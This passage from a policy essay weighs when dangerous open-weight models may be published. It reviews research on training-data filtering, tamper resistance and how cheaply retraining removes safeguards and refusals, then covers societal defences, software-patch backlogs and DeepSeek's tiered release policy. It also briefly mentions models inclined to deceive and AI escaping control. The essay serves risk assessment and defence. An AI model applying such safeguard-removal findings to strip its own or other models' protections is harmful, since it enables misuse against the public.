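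Refusals can also weaken by accident. A hospital that trains a model on its own harmless records may erode them without noticing.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes hazardous text before training starts, so the model never learns what it contains. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of AISI and the research group EleutherAI. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in how strictly their training data was filtered.

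The filter had two stages. The first was a simple search for words associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". More than nine in ten documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged the rest. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

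To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a public multiple-choice test on related but fairly harmless biology. The test was easy to game: always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

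O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. They report that the models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the longest attack they ran. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of them failed quickly even when the new training text was ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which did nothing to restore the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

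Filtering failed when someone supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. An additional defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made the models bad at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

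O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is only partly convincing, because a model can also explain a paper to a novice or combine it with many others. But a model trained without virology may fail to search for the right papers. Casper and colleagues suspect that models, like people, search less well when they lack background in a subject, but they know of no direct test on large models.

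### How long the ignorance lasts

Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run of that length costs less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands.

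They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The collection of biology texts they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the collection was designed to be fairly harmless. A truly dangerous one would need scarcer expertise. That is a serious obstacle for a novice working alone but a minor one for a state weapons programme. If anyone overcomes it and shares the retrained model, others won't have to.

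In some fields, the data left out of training is publicly available. To design and understand proteins, biologists use models that predict missing parts of protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, trained such models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at viral proteins but about as good at others, and the difference grew with model size. But retraining on public sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 even at the largest size.

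Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two prominent open models, leave out many viruses. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models learned little about one family of viruses from data on the others. Restricting access to the most dangerous data might therefore achieve more than filtering it out of a single model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered version's advantage can disappear or even reverse. Filtering may be useful, but it does not by itself guarantee resistance to tampering.

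Other results are more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in compute.

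Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. A developer can therefore both filter the data and train the model to refuse.

In both sets of experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but nobody has tested whether this holds for frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. A more capable model might learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, or work out the missing facts from harmless ones.

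### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can also try to make further training less effective. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. Others, known as unlearning, try to erase knowledge from a finished model.

The inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best fail within several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might work better if developers applied them during the main phase of training instead of afterwards.

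In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried a similar method, again using medicine as the stand-in. They removed the fifth of the training data most related to medicine. Then, once every 50 steps, they reversed the normal training update on some of the removed text, making the model worse at predicting it. They measured how much medical text it took to train each model to match one trained on all the data. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

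| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20, and its advantage grew with model size. But the two million tokens needed are still only about a ten-thousandth of what that model had trained on. Suppression had lost its lead over token filtering by the end of the longest attack when the models were tested on medical questions, as opposed to predicting medical text. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

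Filtering documents withstood about 0.1 million tokens of further training in this experiment and up to 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, roughly 3,000 times as many. The two studies used different models, subjects and tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, a skill it can pick up quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it difficult factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi also gave their attacker the training settings that worked fastest. A developer that advertises how many tokens its safeguard withstands therefore tells readers very little unless it also describes the test.

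### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Developers have to filter data before training, months before they can test how dangerous the model is. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method that lets developers decide later. Most of the researchers work at the technology company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

The model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Ordinary text trains the core. Text about virology passes through both the core and the virology module. It always changes the module but only sometimes changes the core. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

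Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module reduced the model's knowledge of that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data. The researchers needed only one training run to produce the five versions they wanted, instead of the five runs that filtering would have required. The two methods gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

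When only half the training data had labels, deleting modules removed hazardous knowledge better than filtering did. After the modules were deleted, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model trained with 60 per cent of the computing. The filtered model did as well as one trained with 85 per cent, because the unlabelled hazardous text had stayed in its training data. This difference matters in practice because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

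A developer could host the complete version of such a model for vetted virologists and publish the version without the virology module. MiniMax's restricted public version of M4 would be easier to produce if the restricted abilities were in a separate module. A developer would have to guard the removed module closely, because anyone who stole it could presumably put it back into the public model.

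In July, Anthropic's reply to the open letter on open weights cited this research as a promising way to make open models safer. The research is promising, but the tests of its durability were mild. Roland and colleagues retrained the stripped models on only about half a million tokens per subject, about 600 times less than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what was removed. They also did not test whether the separation survives the training that later turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

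### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. A model trained on novels and news reports is unlikely to guess how a particular virus behaves in the laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this kind of knowledge with tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

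Even in biology, developers may have to filter training data broadly. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic within it, though this would probably make the model less useful to legitimate biologists. They also note that filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the results depend on how a developer does it.

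Hacking depends much more on general skill. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that in many attacks the attacker works out how a system behaves, infers where it might fail and writes a program to exploit the failure, rather than relying on memorised attack code. A programmer fixing a crash does much the same until the last step. A developer that trains a model to program well could therefore produce a capable hacker even after deleting every example of an attack from the training data.

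Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module does not refute this. They trained it on academic papers, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers. They did not test whether deleting it also made the model worse at breaking into computers.

Developers may have more influence over the later stages of training, such as the practice at finding software flaws that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. Leaving out that practice might have made the model less able to build attacks, and an attacker who wanted to add it would need suitable exercises and a lot of computing power, not just a collection of texts. But the model would also lack a skill that defenders want, and ordinary programming training might teach much of that skill anyway.

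Filtering, the best built-in safeguard, offers some protection against biological misuse, but the clearest evidence that published models have become dangerous concerns hacking. That evidence comes from GLM-5.3 and the Kimi K3 models.

### What a developer would need to show

A safeguard should count in favour of publication only to the extent that it reduces what attackers can do with the published weights. To show that reduction, the developer has to test the exact version it plans to release. Results from an earlier version, or from a small research model trained in the same way, are weak evidence.

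Outsiders should carry out at least some of the attacks, because defences that did well in their inventors' tests have often done badly in other people's. Outside testers need the weights and enough time to design attacks against the particular safeguard. Casper and colleagues warn that a defence can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another, and that most researchers have studied only further training. The developer should therefore report the fewest resources that any successful attack needed, not the average.

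The testers should also give the model search tools and the documents it is missing, since any real attacker could. They should measure performance on realistic tasks, because a low score on a multiple-choice test suggests that the model lacks certain facts, but not that it would be useless to someone in a laboratory.

The developer should estimate what it takes to remove the safeguard, including data and expertise as well as computing, and compare this with the resources of plausible attackers. Suppose a group of trained biologists has a 4 per cent chance of making a dangerous virus with the best model already available, and would have a 9 per cent chance with the new model if it had no safeguard. Filtering lowers the chance to 4 per cent, but an attacker who spends $200,000 can raise it to 8 per cent. The safeguard then removes all of the added risk from groups that cannot afford this,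 but only a fifth of it from groups that can. If one of the groups that can afford it shares the altered model, the safeguard does little to protect against anyone, so the developer should use the 8 per cent figure unless it has good reason to think that nobody will share it.

The cost will also fall while copies of the weights remain available. If it halved every year, $200,000 would become about $6,000 in five years. A safeguard that only delays attackers can still be worth having if defenders will use the time, but the developer should describe it as a delay and estimate how long it will last.

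No developer has shown all this for a model near the frontier. Filtering is still worth doing because it is inexpensive and would limit the damage if someone stole a hosted model's weights. But a developer should not assume that a filtered model is safe to publish. It should give the model the same worst-case testing as any other and judge it by what the testers recover. If they recover too little to pose a significant threat, the default against open-sourcing does not apply.

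## How stronger defences in society change the decision

The harm people can do with a published model depends partly on how well others protect themselves. A model that writes convincing emails in a manager's name is much more dangerous to a company that pays invoices on the basis of an email alone than to one that always phones first to check. A developer could therefore withhold a model now and safely publish the same weights later, once enough potential victims had changed how they work. Concordia AI and Z.ai allow for this in their framework, which requires developers to assess societal resilience, among other factors.

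### How adaptation reduces harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways to reduce harm from AI. One is to influence which capabilities exist and who can use them, as a developer does by withholding weights. The other is adaptation, which the paper defines as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of availability. The distinction is similar to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

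Adaptation comes in three kinds, which Bernardi and colleagues apply to attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids:

- **Avoidance** makes people less likely to attempt an attack, for example because states cooperate to catch and prosecute those who do.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example because the grid's operators have repaired flaws in their software.
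- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack, for example because hospitals have backup power.

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. Each kind of adaptation reduces one of these factors, so several modest measures can have a large combined effect. If avoidance cut attempts by 20 per cent, defence halved the chance of success, and remedy halved the damage, expected harm would fall to a fifth of its original level (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2).

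Stronger defences can make attacks less likely while increasing the harm that a model adds. Suppose a gang has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a company without a new model and a 30 per cent chance with it. The company then trains its staff to spot clumsy phishing emails, which lowers the chances to 5 per cent without the model and 20 per cent with it. Break-ins become rarer either way, but the model now adds 15 percentage points instead of 10. A developer therefore can't conclude from falling crime figures that its model has become safer to publish. It has to know how well the new defences work against attackers who have the model.

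Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to adapt, meaning that it keeps identifying new risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and checking whether they work. They expect this capacity to matter more over time because withholding models becomes harder as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company said it could offer the same performance for a tenth of that. But societies can adapt very slowly. They took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known, far longer than any developer could delay its competitors.

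### From access to protection

Giving defenders a powerful model lowers the risk only once they have used it to make something that works, such as a software patch, and the people at risk have installed it.

Publishing a security fix can raise the risk of attack until users receive the update. The Firefox browser's code is public, so anyone can read a fix and work out what flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates.

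Defences also have to be deployed very widely. Suppose 60 per cent of organisations install a fix that stops 90 per cent of attacks on them. Successful attacks fall by 54 per cent if attackers choose their victims at random, but may hardly fall at all if attackers can scan the internet for organisations without the fix. Criminals who will rob anyone look for the worst-protected victims, so a developer should pay more attention to those victims than to the average level of protection. The average is also a poor guide when a determined attacker has singled out a particular bank, because the bank's safety then depends on what it has installed itself.

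### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited time before the capabilities of the most advanced models reach models that anyone can get. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation indefinitely would fail, because the cost of reproducing it drops quickly once someone has achieved it. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

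She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability, which she supports as long as the delay is limited. Researchers can also get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that defenders start sooner. Despite its title, her essay fits well with a default of withholding "at least initially". It also implies that a delay helps only to the extent that defenders make progress during it.

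The buffers have been short in 2026. Epoch AI finds that since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. It puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In July, AISI found gaps of four and five months on short hacking tasks.

Four months is barely enough time for ordinary software repair. The industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the programme that gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. If defenders find a flaw on the first day of a 120-day buffer and take 85 days to patch it, users have five weeks to install the patch before the model is opened. If they find it on day 60 and work at the same speed, attackers get the open model 25 days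 before the patch is ready.

Toner's larger proposals, such as helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, would take much longer. The operators would also face more capable attackers by the time they finished. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and finds the task length at which the best models succeed half the time. Among models released since 2024, this length has doubled every 5.7 months. At that pace, it would grow about 18-fold during a two-year project.

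Toner acknowledged that a buffer might be too short and that fast progress could bring several threats at once, but she still thought using the available time was a better plan than trying to stop the spread. She limited the argument to misuse and was much less hopeful that societies could adapt to AI that escapes human control.

However, a buffer starts with the warning, which can come well before the release of a dangerous model. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this. Anyone who took that warning seriously has had more than a year to prepare.

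### Cybersecurity: flaws are easier to find than to fix

By May 2026, about a month after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic had concluded that the main obstacle to safer software was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

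A public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) follows the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
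| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers are known to have fixed only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws, though some reports may be false alarms because more than half went straight to maintainers without an outside check. In May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14 per cent. Anthropic said at the time that the number was low because it was still early in the 90-day period, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded.

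The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the later one covers flaws of every severity and includes many recent reports. So they don't show that repair has slowed, but they also give no sign that it is catching up. The dashboard also doesn't measure installation, which is the step that matters most, and Anthropic points out that a released fix may not be widely installed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the shortage of patches strange and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The dashboard partly addresses this objection. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and publishes the details once the disclosure period ends. Outsiders can then check that the details match the fingerprint.

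Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed under the disclosure programme by November. Anthropic says this is largely because the businesses were fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

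This suggests that paying maintainers, or lending them engineers, would now do more for resilience than giving them a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic seems to agree, as it said when it announced the expansion of Glasswing that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes deployed.

### Gold Eagle

The American government is trying to speed up the repair of software flaws through a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) launched it in July under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The Treasury leads the programme, with help from agencies including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

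Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) explains how the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to work. People report flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software analyses the reports and ranks them by importance. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center then decide which flaws to raise with the developers of the affected software. Gold Eagle is also supposed to reduce duplicated searches for flaws and help distribute patches.

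Software flaws need to be fixed faster. The security company Mandiant said in March that attackers' exploits were appearing an average of seven days before the patches. A clearinghouse could spare volunteers from reading the same report many times. It could also tell a water company which of a hundred updates to install first, so it would help with deployment as well as discovery. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, considers this kind of advice an important job for government.

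Other experts doubt that Gold Eagle can handle the volume. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in the disclosure of software flaws, said that the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts, and that without more funding reports could wait for weeks or months. Meanwhile, the reports would sit in a central database of unrepaired flaws that spies and criminals would want to steal. A slow clearinghouse could therefore leave the public less safe than having no clearinghouse.

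Cybersecurity Dive reported at Gold Eagle's launch that the Linux Foundation and Chainguard had already set up similar schemes. It also reported that Gold Eagle relied on a law protecting companies that share security information, and that Congress had extended this law only until the end of September.

The White House announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but did not say how many it had handled or how many fixes had followed. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had helped. A measured fall in the time between a report and an installed fix would give a developer a reason to publish a withheld model, but Gold Eagle's existence alone does not.

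### Biology: defences that take years

Biological defences can work at three points. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, health authorities can detect an outbreak early, and vaccines, drugs and masks can limit its spread.

To screen an order, a company that sells synthetic DNA compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. This can stop an attacker however good a model's advice was. But even if companies with nine-tenths of the market screen their orders, an attacker can get around the checks by finding one supplier that screens poorly or not at all.

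Toner cited the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of what governments should do. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework that came from it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, written after the release of gpt-oss that August, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still called for more rigorous screening. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that screening would stop a determined buyer unless recent tests of suppliers show that it would.

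Early detection is valuable because epidemics can grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, authorities who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner have a sixteenth as many cases to contain. But detection protects people only if someone then isolates the sick or distributes masks and medicine.

A working defence can take a long time to reach most people, as COVID-19 vaccines did. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. That was unusually fast by historical standards, yet a year later about half of the world's people were still not fully vaccinated.

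In Anthropic's reply to the open letter of July 2026, Dario Amodei worries that capable models could let people use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while defence would be a "multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and supplied COVID-19 vaccines. AI might speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of others.

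This argument is convincing about vaccines made after an attack, but some defences can be ready beforehand. Toner lists stockpiles of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and a universal flu vaccine. Amodei also assumes that attackers can easily get the materials, which DNA screening is meant to prevent. Better defences could therefore reduce attackers' advantage, but the most ambitious measures would take years, so Amodei is probably right about the timing.

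Better defences could justify publishing a model with dangerous hacking skills fairly soon after its developer first withheld it, since a few months may be enough to repair a browser. The wait is likely to be much longer for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because a few months is not enough to develop a universal vaccine or build the factories to make it. The developer should also demand stronger evidence before publishing a model of this kind, because deaths in an epidemic are irreversible, while a company can often restore its files after an attack.

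### Whether open weights build resilience

Some supporters of open models would publish before defences are stronger, because they think publication itself makes society more resilient by giving more people the means to defend themselves. Commey describes how these extra defenders could find and fix problems that a few selected partners would never come across, because they look after different software, speak different languages and work under different laws. Many organisations also put off security work until a threat is real, and the publication of a model could prompt them to start.

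The evidence from cybersecurity in 2026 mostly supports Amodei, who doubts that broad access favours defenders. Maintainers already have thousands of reported flaws to fix. Anthropic noted in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Another free model that is good at finding flaws would mainly add to the maintainers' backlog, whereas attackers have no backlog because they need only one flaw and don't have to fix it.

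Open-sourcing a model would do more for resilience if the model were especially good at writing and testing software fixes, because defenders are short of help with that work. It would also help people who can't use a hosted model, as Hugging Face found during its breach. The argument for open-sourcing is weaker in biology, because a free model does not add factories or clinics.

Even if defenders eventually gain more than attackers from a published model, they gain later. An attacker can use the model the day it appears, while a defender has to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair onto other people's machines. Publishing a weak model lets society learn with little risk while defenders catch up. When a model poses a significant threat, it is safer to build the defences before publishing it.

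Supporters of open models have their own reason to prefer that order. Özcan and colleagues warn that one serious misuse could turn the public against them altogether.

### Why an old model can become more dangerous

Attackers also get better at using the models they have. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work out an answer. Anyone who has a model's weights can apply such techniques years after its release.

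A model can become able to do much longer hacking tasks without being retrained. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that when researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry hacking tasks it had failed, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the length of task on which it succeeded half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. That model is closed, but people can give an open one a bigger budget in the same way, and more of them will be able to afford it as computing gets cheaper. Toner mentions a similar danger, that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

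Defences can also get worse. Stockpiled masks expire, new software brings new flaws, and governments cut budgets. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Trump administration greatly weakened the US cybersecurity agency CISA and froze many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators before launching Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security firm Corridor, would rather the government restaffed the agency and rebuilt those partnerships.

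Suppose better tools and cheaper computing raise the expected harm from a published model by 30 per cent a year. Defenders would then have to cut the expected harm by about 23 per cent every year to keep it level (1.3 × 0.77 ≈ 1). A developer that publishes because defences are good today is relying on people it does not control to keep improving them for as long as anyone has a copy of the model. It should therefore leave a safety margin for better tools and be wary of relying on a defence that needs funding every year.

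### Signs that should prompt a review

The developer of a withheld model can measure society's progress directly by testing the model against current defences. Every few months, it could run the same attacks on simulated networks like those of a typical hospital or small company, with the same security updates missing. If the model succeeds as often as before, the new defences have not yet reached the people who need them, even if software vendors have released many patches.

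Other signs need help from governments or independent testers. They could send disguised orders to DNA suppliers, for example, and count how many accept.

| Sign | Supports publishing | Supports waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The model's success against typical networks | It falls from one test to the next, even with the latest tools | It stays level or rises |
| Time from the report of a serious flaw to a fix on most machines | It falls to days, including for small organisations | Reports pile up unrepaired |
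| Disguised test orders for dangerous DNA | Suppliers in every country refuse them | A few suppliers accept |
| Outbreak exercises | Authorities detect the outbreak early and have supplies ready | The response depends on products that don't yet exist |
| Comparable open-weight models | One is already available, so withholding achieves less | None is available |

As with a danger threshold, the developer should choose in advance which signs to use and what results would be good enough. Simple counts are easy to inflate. A thousand patches for trivial flaws might protect people less than one patch for a flaw in software that every hospital uses, so the developer should count serious flaws and installed fixes. Not every sign applies to every model. For example, faster software updates are no reason to publish a model that is dangerous because of the information it can provide about biological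 viruses.

A fixed release date is a poor substitute for these measurements because it arrives whether or not anyone is safer. Suppose that in May 2026 a developer had withheld a model like Mythos Preview and promised to publish its weights on 2 November, expecting maintainers to have fixed most of the flaws by then. They had fixed about one in eight of those Anthropic had reported. A fixed date can also be too late. If operators install the important fixes within six weeks, or a rival publishes an equally capable model, people who need the weights must keep waiting even though the delay does little to make anyone safer.

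Set dates still help ensure that reviews take place. A developer could promise to repeat the tests every three months and publish the results, with an extra review whenever a rival releases a comparable model or someone finds a much better way to use existing ones. If the results were inconclusive, the developer would keep the weights private, explain what was missing and name the date of the next review.

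## When a model judged dangerous may still be published

A developer that reviews a withheld model may publish it because the threat has gone. For example, software makers may have repaired the flaws the model could exploit. The default then stops applying, and the developer needs no special justification. Publishing is an exception to the default only when the threat remains. A developer may make that exception because withholding the model would prevent little harm or have too many drawbacks.

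The difference between declaring a model safe and making an exception for a dangerous one matters to people outside the company. A developer that makes an exception accepts some harm to them, so it owes them an estimate of that harm and a reason for accepting it. A hospital may do nothing if it hears that a model is safe, but it can repair its systems sooner if it hears that a dangerous model is about to become public.

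### DeepSeek's written default

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews repeats a description of it as China's first such policy tailored to open weights. The next day 观察者网 reported that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies users had saved. The outlet gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by every rule in the text.

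DeepSeek recommits to open weights and denies that openness is a risk in itself. It requires separate approvals for hosted services and downloadable weights, so a model can be approved for the website but not for download.

DeepSeek assesses every model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, whether of large populations or a few powerful decision-makers. It rates each area separately because a model with mediocre overall scores may still lead in one dangerous skill. Each rating depends on how the model compares with the best open and closed models.

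| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine safety evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

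A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after safeguards with the company's red lines. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's assessment of frontier risks under an earlier version of that framework. Under DeepSeek's policy, the analysis considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it would enable them to do. The policy has no separate heading for society's defences, although the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai does.

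DeepSeek staff must also estimate each risk in writing, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 智东西. They record how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much risk this release adds, and how much it contributes to the cumulative risk. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), from 凤凰网科技, reports that if they judge the remaining risk unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability. Successfully removing the capability would end the threat, so publishing the model afterwards would not be an exception to the default.

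Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters of its hosted service. This is better than testing only the hosted service, but worst-case testing also requires training away the model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The evaluators also ask whether a model tends to use its dangerous abilities. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports DeepSeek's example, which distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is inclined to. This distinction is useful for assessing the risk of accidents and loss of control, but it gives little reassurance about deliberate misuse, because anyone who has the weights can change the model's inclinations.

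### A strict top tier and a lenient bottom one

At L3, DeepSeek's rule is stricter than the 2023 recommendation by Seger and colleagues, which would let large benefits outweigh a significant threat. DeepSeek requires the risk to stay below the red line by a safety margin. The company counts the benefits of open weights to defenders, ChinaTechNews reports, but no benefit can substitute for that margin. DeepSeek therefore keeps the weights private if the analysis is inconclusive, which is appropriate for the worst dangers.

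DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and does not set a number for the margin. A number would make the requirement much easier to check. Suppose the red line were a 10 per cent chance of completing a certain attack on each attempt. Testers could be 95 per cent confident that the model's true rate was below 10 per cent if it failed 29 attempts in a row, but not if it failed only ten. To be equally confident that the rate was below 5 per cent, half the red line, they would need 59 failures in a row.

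L1, the lowest tier, is much more lenient. A model weaker than the best open one needs no red-line analysis, even if both are dangerous. DeepSeek can still stop the release if its routine evaluation reveals an unacceptable risk, but nobody has to justify an exception. In effect, a dangerous model is presumed acceptable if a stronger one is already available.

### Four grounds for publishing

A developer could give four main reasons for publishing a model it once judged dangerous, and each affects the expected harm differently. In the earlier invented example, the model gives each of 1,000 novices a 0.1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, so publishing it adds one expected attack.

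| Ground for publishing | What is different | Attacks added by publication | Total expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A nearly equal model is already open | Novices already have a 0.09% chance | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Defenders need a copy they can run | The benefits are larger | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Built-in safeguards have proved durable | The published model gives novices only a 0.01% chance | 0.1 | 0.1 |
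| Protection is widely deployed | Nine in ten attacks now fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If durable safeguards or deployed protections reduce the threat enough, the developer no longer needs an exception to publish the model. The existence of an equivalent open model, or defenders' need for the model, does not reduce the total danger people face, so a developer that relies on either reason has to justify publishing despite that danger.

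### An equal model is already open

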